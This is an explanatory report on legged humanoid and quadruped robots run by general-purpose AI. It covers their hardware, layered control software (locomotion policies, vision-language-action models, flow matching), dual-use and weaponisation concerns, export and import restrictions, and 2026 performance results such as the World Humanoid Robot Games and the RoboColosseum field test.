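# Humanoid and Quadruped Robots Under General-Purpose AI Control, and Their Use as Weapons

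## What are these robots, and why do they worry people?

A humanoid robot has two arms and a roughly human shape, and usually walks on two legs. A quadruped robot walks on four legs and is often called a robot dog. Engineers have built experimental versions of both for decades, but companies have only recently begun selling them in quantity as general-purpose robots, which owners can set to many different tasks by changing the software or instructions without changing the hardware. The same model may read gauges in a chemical plant, carry a camera into a building ahead of the police, or serve as a student's research project. Some of these robots have also carried guns. *Chinese military's rifle-toting robot dogs raise concerns in Congress* (Shane, 2024) reported that US lawmakers wanted military officials to examine the threat from these robot dogs.

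### The bodies

Three models on sale illustrate most of the physical features of these robots. Unitree, the Chinese company that dominates the quadruped market, makes the G1, a humanoid 1.32 metres tall, and the Go2, a quadruped 70 centimetres long. Boston Dynamics, an American company 80 percent owned by the Korean carmaker Hyundai, makes Spot, a larger quadruped.

Each joint has an electric motor. Unitree's basic G1 has 23 (six in each leg, five in each arm, and one at the waist), and adding three-fingered hands and extra wrist and waist joints brings the total to as many as 43. A quadruped has only 12. According to Boston Dynamics' *About Spot*, each of Spot's legs has two motors at the hip and one at the knee.

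A robot has to measure distance to place its feet and avoid walls. The G1 and Go2 use lidar, which sends out laser light and measures the reflections, and the G1 also has a depth camera. Spot uses five pairs of stereo cameras, which see all the way around it but only out to about four metres. A computer inside the body turns the readings into commands for the motors. The robots send pictures and receive instructions over Wi-Fi and, on some versions of the Go2, the mobile phone network. Unitree also sends software updates this way, so the company can change how a robot behaves after selling it.

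The specifications in Unitree's *New Creature of Embodied AI* and Boston Dynamics' *Spot* allow a comparison with the G1.

| | Unitree G1 | Unitree Go2 | Boston Dynamics Spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | humanoid | quadruped | quadruped |
| Weight | about 35 kg | about 15 kg | 33.8 kg |
| Joint motors | 23 to 43 | 12 | 12 |
| Time on one battery | about 2 hours | 1 to 2 hours; 2 to 4 with a larger battery | about 90 minutes |
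| Load | 2 to 3 kg per arm | 7 to 8 kg | 14 kg |

Before tax and shipping, the cheapest Go2 costs $1,600 and the cheapest G1 costs $13,500. *Quadruped State of The Market* (Knuhtsen, Patel and Ciminelli, 2025) attributes the arrival of practical quadrupeds to steady improvement in components. A battery that weighed about 12 kg in 2010 now weighs about 6 kg. Electric motors replaced hydraulic ones, which were heavy, leaked and cost thousands of dollars. The price of lidar fell by orders of magnitude.

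### Why legs

The usual reason for giving a robot legs is that it has to move through places built for people, even though wheels are simpler and usually faster. Boston Dynamics' *FAQ* lists stairs, gaps, loose cables and small changes in floor height among the things that hinder wheels and tracks. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that a tracked robot may have only 4 to 6 cm of ground clearance and a wheeled one up to 12 cm, while Spot can step up 30 cm. One of the vehicles they describe needs 2.5 metres to turn, while most quadrupeds are only about a metre long. Tracked robots can sometimes climb stairs, but they risk toppling over. Rubble poses much the same difficulty as stairs, but is irregularly spaced. Small flying drones avoid the ground, but their batteries last 30 to 45 minutes and turbulence near a wall can bring them down.

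A company that sells legged robots has a commercial reason to stress the advantages of legs, but analysts who doubt the military value of robots also concede that wheels and tracks are severely limited on rough ground.

A humanoid has hands as well as feet, which could in theory let it combine mobility, climbing and handling objects, Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, told Reuters (*From dance floor to war*). But humanoids are harder to balance. A sprinting humanoid must correct its balance within milliseconds, and a single small error can make it fall (Walia, 2026, *China is exploring humanoid robots for war*).

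### Who decides what

The word "autonomous" causes a good deal of confusion here, because several kinds of control can run in one body at once.

In teleoperation, or remote control, a person steers the robot from a distance the whole time. A police officer who uses a tablet to walk Spot up to a suspicious package is teleoperating it. In scripted movement, the robot plays back a sequence that people worked out beforehand, such as a dance routine. Zhang (2026) describes humanoids performing kung fu and mass choreography at China's televised new year gala. Viewers could learn a lot about the robots' balance from this performance, but very little about how well they make decisions.

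With supervised autonomy, a person sets the task and its limits, the robot carries it out, and the person can step in. Spot works this way on inspection rounds. Operators set the route, and the robot repeats it, finding its own way past obstacles. With full autonomy, the machine chooses how to reach a goal, and nobody stands by to correct it. The closest everyday example is a driverless taxi, where the passenger names a destination and the car handles the driving. Legged robots were less autonomous than that in October 2025, when Knuhtsen and colleagues judged that Unitree's own software probably offered little more than scripted actions and teleoperation. Other firms sell more capable software for the same kinds of robot.

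Even a teleoperated legged robot has some autonomy. Nobody could keep it balanced by controlling a dozen motors by hand, so the operator chooses a direction, and a trained program called a locomotion policy works out the steps. In a brochure for universities, Boston Dynamics (2023) describes Spot switching gaits by itself on gravel, grass, kerbs and stairs. The operator may still decide everything else, including where the robot goes, what it looks at and when it stops.

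An armed robot is not necessarily an autonomous weapon. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person switches it on, it attacks when sensor readings match a general "target profile", such as the shape or infrared signature of a type of vehicle. Autonomous navigation alone does not meet this definition, so a robot dog that climbs stairs by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a soldier aims and fires its rifle by radio. The definition does cover a simple landmine, even though it never moves and needs no AI.

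*These terrifying robots could be the future of war* (Noone, 2026) describes an attack in Ukraine in which operators killed a five-man Russian squad near Dobropillya using three drones and two ground vehicles with large-calibre machine guns. The operators controlled the machines from a distance.

It can be unclear whether a weapon is autonomous. According to Reuters, the newspaper of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published an article in July 2025 on how humanoids might be authorized to fire on a living target that a human had verified. If the human actually selects the target, the robot is arguably not an autonomous weapon in the Red Cross's sense. But if the human just approves the machine's suggestions, spending a second or two on each, the robot differs little from an autonomous weapon.

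### Dual-use, and three meanings of "restriction"

Dual-use goods serve both civilian and military purposes. Spot is one example. Boston Dynamics forbids anyone to arm it, but armed forces use it unarmed, and the company names hazard inspection, rescue and logistics as suitable military work. Technology also moves from military to civilian use. Reuters has reported that Unitree based the designs of its best-selling robot dogs on innovations that the US military financed. Unitree calls the G1 and Go2 civilian robots and asks buyers not to make dangerous modifications, but a maker's label and requests don't show what buyers could attach to a robot.

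People who want to restrict these robots may favour quite different measures. One is an import ban, which keeps foreign robots out of a country's market. The US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), introduced a partial ban in July when it added foreign-made humanoids and quadrupeds to its Covered List. New models on that list generally cannot get the authorisation that most electronics need before sale in the United States. Shops may still sell previously approved models, owners may keep their robots, and the rule does not cover federal government purchases.

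Under an export control, a government requires sellers to get permission before they send robots, parts, software or know-how to foreign buyers, and it can refuse. The control is effective only where the buyer depends on the seller. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, notes that Chinese humanoid makers still rely on others for part of their AI technology. Sellers also do some of the checking themselves. Boston Dynamics, for example, compares every purchase request with the US government's lists of denied persons and entities.

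A limit on arming lets people buy and sell robots but forbids making them into weapons. It can be set by contract, law or treaty. Boston Dynamics' terms of sale prohibit using a robot as a weapon or configuring it to hold one, and a customer who breaks them loses the warranty, updates and repairs. The Red Cross wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, but such a treaty would not cover a robot whose gun a soldier fires by remote control.

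These measures cannot replace one another. A country could ban the sale of all Chinese robots, and its soldiers might still face armed ones abroad.

### The worries

The alarm about legged robots combines several concerns that do not depend on each other.

One worry is that armies could field these robots in large numbers. A $1,600 machine is cheap enough to lose, and Chinese manufacturers could supply a great many. They accounted for about 95 percent of humanoid shipments in 2025, by a bank's estimate that Reuters cites. According to a 2026 guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute, machines that can fight are becoming a demographic necessity for China, whose population will shrink by 250 million by 2050; for Russia, which has taken some 1.4 million dead and wounded; and for Germany, which can barely find volunteers for an army of 260,000.

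Software raises a separate problem because a company can copy a program to any number of compatible robots, whereas an army has to train every soldier. Skild AI, an American firm, sells what Knuhtsen and colleagues describe as a single "brain" that lets robots with many different bodies walk and handle objects. MERICS says that foundation models, large AI models that developers adapt to many uses, are changing how robots learn, but that the field is not yet mature. If the approach works, military robots could end up using skills that firms developed for warehouses or building sites, such as getting through a cluttered room.

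People also worry that someone could misuse a robot through its radio link. The US security agencies behind the FCC's decision concluded that hostile actors could use foreign-made robots to spy on Americans or could "remotely commandeer" them. This concern extends to unarmed robots outside the military, including any networked machine with cameras and motors in a home or a power station.

The remaining worry is who decides to use force. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the Red Cross's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", by which they meant machines targeting humans on their own (Al-Monitor, 2026). The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) raises the practical concern that the user of such a weapon probably will not know whom or what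 it will strike, or when and where. Armed forces have so far contained that risk through their usual practice. According to the Red Cross's position paper, they generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. Legged robots fit poorly with that practice, because the main reason to give a robot legs is to send it into stairwells and rooms where people live.

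### The case for doubt

Others think much of this overrates the machines. Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, studies, patents and other records and found plenty of military interest, but no evidence that China had deployed an armed humanoid with an operational unit. It described the robots as energy-intensive and unreliable outside controlled demonstrations. According to its maker, a G1 runs for about two hours, and each arm of the basic model can hold about 2 kg, which is less than a loaded military rifle weighs. Parakilas (2026), in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*, notes that in September Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, called for the first "confirmed battlefield result using a humanoid robot" within six months, which suggests he did not think anyone had achieved one.

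The doubters also say that other weapons do the job better. Parakilas argues that wheeled and tracked robots are simpler and cheaper than humanoids, and that their lower profile may help them survive. Chou told Reuters that even a quadruped would generally be cheaper than a humanoid for reconnaissance or carrying supplies, and easier to field in numbers. All ground robots also need some form of control, and RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) describes the drawbacks of each option. An enemy can jam a radio link. A fibre-optic cable resists jamming but limits the robot's range, and shrapnel can cut it. Autonomy would remove the need for a constant link, but it takes so much computing power that the robot becomes much more expensive. RAND expects ground robots to matter most in support work such as evacuating the wounded, bringing up supplies and clearing mines.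 It also notes that remotely operated robots do not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs, which somewhat weakens the demographic argument.

Walia, who works on robot simulation and control, is less reassured. He considers the mechanical problems of humanoids largely solved, and cites the robot that ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds in Beijing in August 2026, faster than any human has. The sprint is weak evidence about combat, since a running track has no mud, wire or gunfire. It is better evidence of how fast the engineering is advancing, which is what much of the disagreement is about. Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told Reuters that he did not see humanoids as practical battlefield systems now, but that in five to ten years they "could very well be". The first obstacle on RAND's own list is ground that wheels cannot cross, which the makers of legged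 robots hope their machines will handle. Doubts about combat also have little bearing on spying or remote seizure, since a robot that would fail in a trench may work well in an office.

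## How does an AI model control a walking robot?

A general-purpose robot usually runs several programs at once. A large, slow model interprets instructions using the camera images, and a smaller, faster one produces movements. The locomotion policy keeps the robot upright during those movements, and simple controllers at the joints drive the motors. Engineers split the work because a model large enough to interpret "tidy the kitchen" may need a tenth of a second or more for each answer, and a two-legged robot must correct its balance many times in that interval.

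Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CT-VAM*, give a more formal reason for the split. They argue that once a program has a compact code for the task and the robot's current sensor readings, the wording of the instruction adds almost no information about what movements should come next. A robot told to put a cup on a shelf doesn't need to reread the sentence while its hand is moving. The argument assumes that the code keeps everything in the wording that matters for movement, which is easier to arrange for a fixed list of tasks than for open-ended requests. Their movement model receives a task number instead of a sentence, and with 68 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) it is small enough to run on the robot.

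### From instruction to motor

*SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that the chipmaker Nvidia developed for the Unitree G1. The controller's main parts all run on the robot's onboard computer, at different rates.

| Part | Output | Times per second |
|---|---|---|
| Motion planner | the next 0.8 to 2.4 seconds of movement, as a series of poses | 10 |
| Tracking policy | a target angle for each of 29 joints | 50 |
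| Command loop | commands to the motors | 500 |

The planner turns a request for a speed, a direction and a style of walking into poses. The tracking policy, which is the locomotion policy in this system, compares those poses with the robot's own recent joint angles, joint speeds and tilt, and decides where each joint should go next. A controller at each joint then behaves like a spring with a damper:

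torque = k₁ × (target angle − actual angle) − k₂ × joint speed

The first term pulls the joint towards its target, and the second stops it from overshooting.

Quadrupeds can use a similar arrangement. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained for HOUND, a robot from the South Korean technical university KAIST. The policy chooses between two gaits twice a second and updates its joint commands 100 times a second. HOUND's joint controllers use a k₁ of 80 and a k₂ of 2, so if a motionless knee is 0.1 radians (about six degrees) short of its target, the spring term applies a torque of 8 newton-metres.

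The planner or the policy still needs commands, which can come from a person with a gamepad or virtual-reality headset, or from a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Luo and colleagues connected Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 to their controller. For most tasks, GR00T bypassed the planner and sent the tracking policy 64 numbers encoding a whole-body movement, plus 14 for the hand joints. This was the same tracking policy that followed the gamepad.

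### "Carry the box upstairs"

Suppose someone tells a humanoid to carry a box up the stairs. The slow model uses the camera images to break the request into steps that the movement model can handle, such as walking to the box, gripping it with both hands, walking to the stairs and climbing them. The slow model doesn't need to intervene again until the robot finishes a step or something goes wrong.

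For the current step of the task, the movement model outputs perhaps a second of motion. The hands move to either side of the box and press inwards, and the legs straighten. As the box leaves the floor, the combined weight of robot and box shifts forward. The movement model does not need to calculate how this affects balance, because the tracking policy corrects for it. The policy has ten sets of readings covering the last fifth of a second, and if they show the body tipping, it changes the target angles at the ankles and hips so that the robot leans back. The joint controllers turn the new angles into torque. On the stairs, the robot also has to find the edge of each step, which the box may hide from the cameras.

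The robot will not move exactly as the upper layers command. Yang, Rong and colleagues (2026) call this difference the action–execution gap in *HWAM*. For example, a model may command a humanoid to move its trunk and extend an arm at the same time. If the balance controller alters the trunk movement to prevent a fall, the hand ends up in the wrong place. To address this, the researchers train the upper model to predict both the movement to command and the posture the body will actually reach, so that it learns what the lower layers tend to change.

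Existing systems can do different parts of this example. The G1 that Luo and colleagues used has picked up a drill, put it in a box and carried the box to a shelf. It probably could not have carried the box upstairs. The researchers removed stair-climbing recordings from the training data because the robot could not physically reproduce them, and the tracking policy receives no camera images to locate steps. HOUND's policy can find and climb steps, but Kang and colleagues did not train it to handle objects.

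### Learning to walk in a simulator

Engineers used to write balance controllers from the equations of motion. The equations work as long as they describe the ground correctly, but friction and contact are hard to model. Most of the recent controllers come instead from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. A simulated robot tries movements, receives a numerical reward at each moment, and adjusts its network to make rewarding movements more likely. Formally, it maximises the expected value of

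r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When the simulated robot falls, the attempt ends and it earns nothing more, so staying upright pays even if no rule mentions it. A simulator can run many copies of the robot at once, faster than real time, and the falls break nothing.

*Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022) describes an early success, a controller that combined camera and distance data with the robot's sense of its own joints. The combination matters, according to the paper, because sight lets a robot adjust its steps before it touches the ground, but snow and vegetation can look like solid obstacles. According to vladlen.info's *Paper published in Science Robotics*, the controller learned entirely in simulation and then took a robot on an hour-long mountain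 hike in Switzerland without a fall. It also ran the legged robots of the team that won the Subterranean Challenge, a contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

The reward determines what the robot learns. Kang and colleagues rewarded HOUND mainly for moving at a commanded speed, drawn at random between 1 metre per second backwards and 7 forwards. They made the simulated stairs, gaps, hurdles and stepping stones harder as it improved. A reward for speed alone does not specify how to move, so a policy trained from scratch can take a long time to find a good gait, or settle on an awkward one. To avoid this, they first used a simplified model of the robot, confined to two dimensions and flat ground, to generate 180,000 short examples of trotting and bounding. This took about eight minutes and yielded 15.5 hours of movement. Each example included the torques that produced it,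 and a network learned to reproduce those torques from a compact code of 16 numbers.

During reinforcement learning, HOUND's policy outputs the 16-number code, 12 corrections (one per joint) and one number that sets whether the robot trots or bounds. The learned torques contribute more than the corrections on flat ground, but the corrections contribute more when the robot jumps a log, which the flat-ground examples never included. The corrections also grew when one of the robot's legs broke during a walk, and HOUND kept its balance. At a commanded speed of 2 metres per second, it trotted over an obstacle 17.5 cm high and bounded over one 44 cm high.

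Humanoids can learn from a different kind of reward, because people have been recording human movement for films and games for decades. Luo and colleagues rewarded the simulated G1 for matching a recorded motion frame by frame, with penalties for jerky movement. They removed movements a G1 cannot do from about 700 hours of motion capture, then trained on the remaining 611 hours using 128 processors for a week. Older methods needed a new reward for each skill, such as dancing or getting up from the floor. With motion tracking, the recording defines the goal, so adding a skill mostly means adding recordings.

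A policy that works in a simulator may fail on a real robot because the simulated motors, floor and sensors differ slightly from the real ones. Engineers usually address this by varying the simulation during training. Luo and colleagues randomized the physical parameters, occasionally shoved the simulated robot and disturbed the motions it was supposed to follow. A policy that copes with all these variations is more likely to work in the real world. The match between simulation and reality is still imperfect, especially where the robot touches the ground. The G1's feet were on average 29 mm from their intended positions in simulation and 54 mm in reality, while the error in the upper body hardly changed.

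Training a robot to use vision takes an extra stage. In the simulator, Kang and colleagues could give the policy an exact height map of the terrain, which no real robot has. They then trained a second network to produce the same internal summary of the terrain from depth-camera and lidar data alone. The camera sees about 3 metres ahead, but a robot that runs at more than 4 metres per second and chooses its gait twice a second must see over 4 metres ahead to make two decisions before it reaches that ground. The lidar provides the extra range. HOUND then covered 1.1 km of campus and 340 metres of forest trail with no further training outside the simulator.

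### Vision-language-action models

Reinforcement learning in simulation works well for walking, but folding a shirt is harder to simulate and hard to write a reward for. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) mostly learn by imitation instead. Developers start with a vision-language model, which has learned from web data to connect pictures with text, and train it further to output robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, traces the term to Google's RT-2 of 2023. RT-2 wrote actions as text, as a chatbot writes words. It could apply what it had learned from the web to objects that were not in its robot training data, but its largest version produced only one to three actions a second.

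The basic training example is a recording of a person teleoperating a robot through a task, with the camera images, the joint positions, the person's commands and a description in words. Such recordings are expensive, so developers add other data. Nvidia's first GR00T model also learned from human video, 780,000 simulated demonstrations and about 300,000 clips made by a video generator. Newer models can also learn from failed attempts. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained *π0.7*, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence, on recordings labelled with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. A model trained on good and bad attempts without these labels would learn a mediocre mixture of the two. The labels teach the model how they differ, and the operator then always asks for quality 5 and no mistakes.

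Most VLAs for handling objects output an action chunk, a short series of future actions, instead of one action at a time. This makes movement smoother and stops small errors from building up at every step. A π0.7 chunk has 50 steps, which is one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps, then switches to a new chunk based on fresh images. To keep the robot from pausing several times a second, the model computes the next chunk while the robot is still moving. It treats the actions the robot will carry out during that computation as fixed and fills in the rest so that the two chunks join smoothly.

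### Flow matching

Training a robot by imitation can fail when people do the same task in different ways. If half the people in the training data steered the robot's hand to the left of a vase and half to the right, a network trained to output the single motion closest to all the examples will average them and hit the vase. Most leading VLAs now produce their chunks with flow matching, which avoids this by turning random noise into one of the good motions.

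Let A be a recorded action chunk and e a chunk of random noise of the same size. In training, the program picks a number t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

x = tA + (1 − t)e

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the recorded action. As t rises, x moves in a straight line from e to A with velocity A − e. The network v sees the mixture x, the value of t and the robot's observations o, but it does not see A or e separately. Training adjusts it to make the squared error

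‖v(x, t, o) − (A − e)‖²

as small as possible on average. To act, the program draws fresh noise, sets t to 0 and repeatedly moves x a short way in the direction that the network gives, until t reaches 1. In π0.7 this takes five steps.

The vase shows why several steps are necessary. Write "pass on the left" as −1 and "pass on the right" as +1, and suppose the noise comes out at 0.5. At t = 0 the noise contains no clue about which way to go, so the best guess for A is the average, 0, and the velocity is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. One full-length step would land on 0, in the vase. Five steps with a perfectly trained network take x from 0.5 to 0.40, 0.33, 0.34, 0.60 and finally 1.00. Once x has become slightly more consistent with passing on the right, the network's guess shifts that way, and each step strengthens the choice. Noise of −0.5 would have ended at −1. (Some developers let t run from action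 to noise instead, which reverses the signs but changes nothing else.)

### From π0 to today's models

Later models followed the design of π0, which Physical Intelligence released in October 2024. It joined a vision-language model to a smaller "action expert" that used flow matching, and learned from about 10,000 hours of teleoperation on seven robot set-ups. Kadam and Parsa report that it needed 73 milliseconds to produce each chunk of actions and could control a robot at up to 50 actions a second. Its successor, π0.5, first wrote itself a short subtask, such as picking up a plate, and cleaned homes that it had not seen in training. A later version improved through reinforcement learning on its own attempts at jobs such as making espresso.

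π0.7, from April 2026, has about 5 billion parameters, of which 860 million belong to the action expert. The main change is in what the model receives. Ai and colleagues give it the overall task, the current subtask, the quality labels and, if useful, pictures of what the cameras should see a few seconds from now. A separate image generator draws these pictures and refreshes them at least every four seconds. "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grip the handle, but a picture of the gripper around it does. A person can also talk the robot through an unfamiliar job step by step, as they did with loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The developers can then use the transcript to train the part that writes subtasks, so that the robot can do the job alone.

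Nvidia's GR00T models are designed for humanoids, and the company publishes them for others to adapt. The first version, N1, ran its vision-language part 10 times a second and produced 120 actions a second. Version N1.7, the latest that Kadam and Parsa cover, has 3 billion parameters and adds 20,000 hours of first-person video of people using their hands to the training data. It represents actions as changes in the position of a hand or gripper, which makes human and robot data compatible. Nvidia documents N1.5 and later versions only in release notes, so outsiders cannot check the reported gains as they could with a paper.

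Google's Gemini Robotics has a large model that runs in a data centre and a smaller decoder on the robot that turns the model's output into movement. The process takes about a quarter of a second from image to action. Version 1.5, from October 2025, reasons in words between actions and has transferred skills among a pair of small table-top arms, a pair of industrial arms and a humanoid. In February 2025, the American humanoid maker Figure announced Helix, which combines a slow model for understanding with a fast one for movement. Figure has described Helix in company announcements, which give outsiders less information for comparison than a technical paper would.

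### Models that predict what will happen

A VLA learns which action people took in a given situation, but its training doesn't directly teach it how the action changes the world. A world-action model also learns to predict the images that will follow. Developers usually start with a video generator, which has been trained on footage of many objects falling, sliding and bending, and train it to produce future video and robot actions together. Kadam and Parsa describe one such model, Nvidia's DreamZero, which has 14 billion parameters and learned from about 500 hours of robot data, a twentieth of what π0 used. After each chunk, it replaces the frames it predicted with the real ones so that its errors do not accumulate. World-action models tend to be worse than VLAs at following language, because video teaches them how things move but not what those things are called.

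Generating video is also slow. Dao, Yamsani and colleagues (2026) report in *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* that DreamZero takes three seconds per decision on a data-centre processor, while π0.5 takes 65 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. DreamZero's developers report about seven updates a second after heavy optimisation. Different hardware may explain part of the disagreement, but both speeds are too slow to keep a robot balanced, so a walking robot would still need a separate locomotion policy.

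Several groups are now trying to keep the benefit without the delay. Dao and colleagues train a small VLA to match the internal features of a world model, then discard the world model. The resulting policy responds in 32 milliseconds. Yang and colleagues have their humanoid model predict video during part of its training, but when it runs, it predicts only postures and actions. π0.7 uses generated images of the near future, so it falls between the two families, and the distinction between them may not last.

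### Moving a skill to another body

A command for one robot's elbow won't work on a robot with a different arm. To get around this, some developers describe actions by where the hand should go and have each robot calculate its own joint angles. Some add a label to the prompt that names the robot. Others train a network to produce a shared code for movement. *WLA³* (Liu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to compress the change between one moment and the next into 32 numbers, using recordings of both people and robots. Its policy learns to predict those numbers together with the commands for a particular robot. Developers can then use human video to train the shared part and robot recordings to train the translation into motor commands. As the training data grew from 5,000 to 20,000 hours, the average success rate on six real-robot tasks rose from 58 to 82 percent.

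In the clearest demonstration, Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold a T-shirt with a pair of industrial arms for which it had no laundry data. These arms were longer and much heavier than the ones that had supplied most of its training data, and they stood at the sides of the table, so copying the old movements would not have worked. The robot did about as well as experienced operators when they first tried to fold a shirt with the same arms by remote control.

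Balance transfers between robots less readily than handling, because it depends on the robot's weight, leg length and motors. Kang and colleagues report early results on other quadrupeds, including Unitree's Go1, and on HOUND standing on two legs. They adapt the method to a new robot by generating new example movements and training again, which is easy to repeat with a simulator and eight minutes of data generation. A company that wants to put one "brain" into many machines can therefore keep the upper layers and replace the lowest one.

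### Language models as planners

The top layer can be a general vision-language model rather than a robot model. It can break a request into steps, choose among the robot's existing skills and change the plan when a step fails. Kadam and Parsa describe NaVILA, which steers legged robots this way. Its language model processes the camera images about once a second and issues short commands in words, and a locomotion policy trained by reinforcement learning carries them out. Mobility VLA needed no training of its own for movement. Someone films a tour of a building, a language model finds the place in the film that matches the request, and a conventional navigation program drives the robot there.

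Because the planner gives the lower layers instructions in words, a developer can replace it with a better one without retraining the leg controller. Progress in general AI models can therefore improve robots' planning quickly. It does less for grip and balance, which the lower layers still have to learn from robot data or simulation. A planner in a data centre needs a network connection, which an enemy can jam.

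### Why the software does not reveal its purpose

The skills in this section can be used in civilian, military and police work. A robot that can climb stairs with a parcel can also climb them with ammunition, and one that can map a factory to find a leaking valve can map a building before a raid. Following a person is a standard task for Uni-NaVid, one of the navigation models in Kadam and Parsa's survey, as is finding an object. A robot that can follow a person could carry a nurse's supplies, a soldier's pack or a surveillance camera. A robot hand that can use a drill can also use other tools with a grip and a trigger, such as guns.

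The people who develop these skills often intend them for both civilian and military use. KAIST's announcement of the HOUND research lists disaster sites, defence missions and industrial inspection as uses for it. South Korea's industry ministry and its Agency for Defense Development both funded the work, and one of the two lead authors then worked at the defence agency. But the training consisted of stairs, hurdles, gaps and rough ground, and an inspector who examined the finished policy would find nothing that marked it as military.

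Combat clips in the training data do not necessarily mean that a robot can fight. About 50,000 of the 317,000 clips that Luo and colleagues used are classed as combat, including sword fighting and martial arts. The clips come from a general motion-capture collection that also includes hip-hop and zombie walks. The policy learned only to copy the movements without falling over, and it has no means of recognising an opponent.

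A program that identifies armoured vehicles or aims a rifle has few civilian uses, so a government could reasonably treat it as military. But a developer can add such a program to an existing robot as a separate layer, just as Luo and colleagues added GR00T to a controller that had been taking commands from a gamepad. Armed forces would still have to adapt and test the civilian layers for mud, heavy loads and lost radio links, but they could start with the GR00T models and the code for SONIC, which Nvidia has published.

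## What can the robots do reliably today?

In 2026 a humanoid ran 100 metres faster than any person has, and companies reported that factory robots worked whole shifts with few or no errors. But when researchers tested robot AI models at 124 real-world sites that autumn, no model completed more than 13 percent of the tasks in any category. These results reflect different abilities. Running on a track mostly requires balance, a factory robot repeats a job it has practised, and a robot in an unfamiliar home has to handle objects and layouts it wasn't prepared for.

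### Running, jumping and falling

The second World Humanoid Robot Games took place in Beijing in August 2026, with 2,056 robots from 16 countries. *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (Zhang, Tao and Sun, 2026) compares the best results with those of the first Games a year earlier.

| Event | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 21.50 s | 8.64 s |
| 400 metres | 1 min 28.03 s | 38.15 s |
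| 1,500 metres | 6 min 34.40 s | 2 min 21.64 s |
| Standing high jump | 0.96 m | 3.40 m |
| Standing long jump | 1.25 m | 4.83 m |

Tiangong Ultra, from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, won the 100 metres. The human record is 9.58 seconds, but Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* notes that the robots competed in their own categories and conditions, so the times are not strictly comparable. Humanoids can also keep up a high speed over longer distances. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) reports that a robot made by the phone company Honor ran a half-marathon in April in 50 minutes 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record, while navigating by itself.

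Stopping was harder. Several robots in the 100-metre final, including the winner, hit a padded barrier after the finish, and staff sprayed some of them with fire extinguishers. Almost all the runners left on stretchers, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026). In other races, robots collapsed as soon as the starting pistol fired. In Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026), Tang Jian, chief technology officer of the centre that built the winner, gave today's humanoids 60 out of 100 and said the other 40 points depended on stable control over long periods.

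It is not certain that Tiangong Ultra ran the 100 metres in 8.64 seconds without a person steering. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026) reports that all track and other competitive events required full autonomy except "the 100-meter and 400-meter hurdles", which would make the flat 100 metres autonomous. But that summary is too broad, because kickboxing was a competitive event and its teams could choose remote control (北京日报, *机器人自由搏击高度还原真人规则*, 2026). The organisers' June announcement made the 400 metres, the 1,500 metres and the relay fully autonomous, but did not mention the 100 metres (阳, *机器人“全自主”奔跑！世界人形机器人运动会再升级*, 2026).

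Obstacles slowed the robots drastically. The winner of the 400-metre obstacle race took 4 minutes 11 seconds, according to Zhang and Chen (2026) in *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*. It averaged about 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, and took more than six times as long as the best robot in the flat 400 metres. Guo Yijie, who leads Tiangong Ultra's development, told Zhang and Chen that falls are normal in competition and that the robots practise getting up.

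Quadrupeds have a better record than humanoids on rough ground, including the Swiss mountain hike and HOUND's runs across a campus and along a forest trail. Researchers chose these few routes, so the results are better evidence that a quadruped can cross such ground than of how often it would fail.

### Handling objects in unfamiliar places

The most informative test of object handling so far is *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which ran from 17 September to 28 October 2026. It compared eight AI models in places such as offices, homes, food courts and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China. Five were vision-language-action models (VLAs), and three were general AI models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) that controlled the robots through a software interface. At each site, an evaluator made up a task from whatever objects were there and had two models attempt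 it in turn, without knowing which model was which. The models had no human operator and no training on the task. The researchers collected 5,699 of these paired comparisons.

The evaluators also rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10. The models succeeded in 30.7 percent of attempts at tasks rated 1 to 4 and 0.4 percent of attempts at tasks rated 9 or 10. MolmoAct2, the strongest VLA, completed between 6 and 13 percent of its tasks, depending on the skill involved, such as stacking, opening and closing, or using tools.

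Overall, the general AI models did at least as well as the specialised vision-language-action models (VLAs). In 901 comparisons, the general model got further with the task 394 times, the VLA did so 265 times, and the rest were ties. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did clearly better than the VLAs they were compared with, while Grok 4.7 did worse. This suggests that robot training data gives VLAs less of an advantage in new places than one might expect, and that better general models could improve robots' handling as well as their planning.

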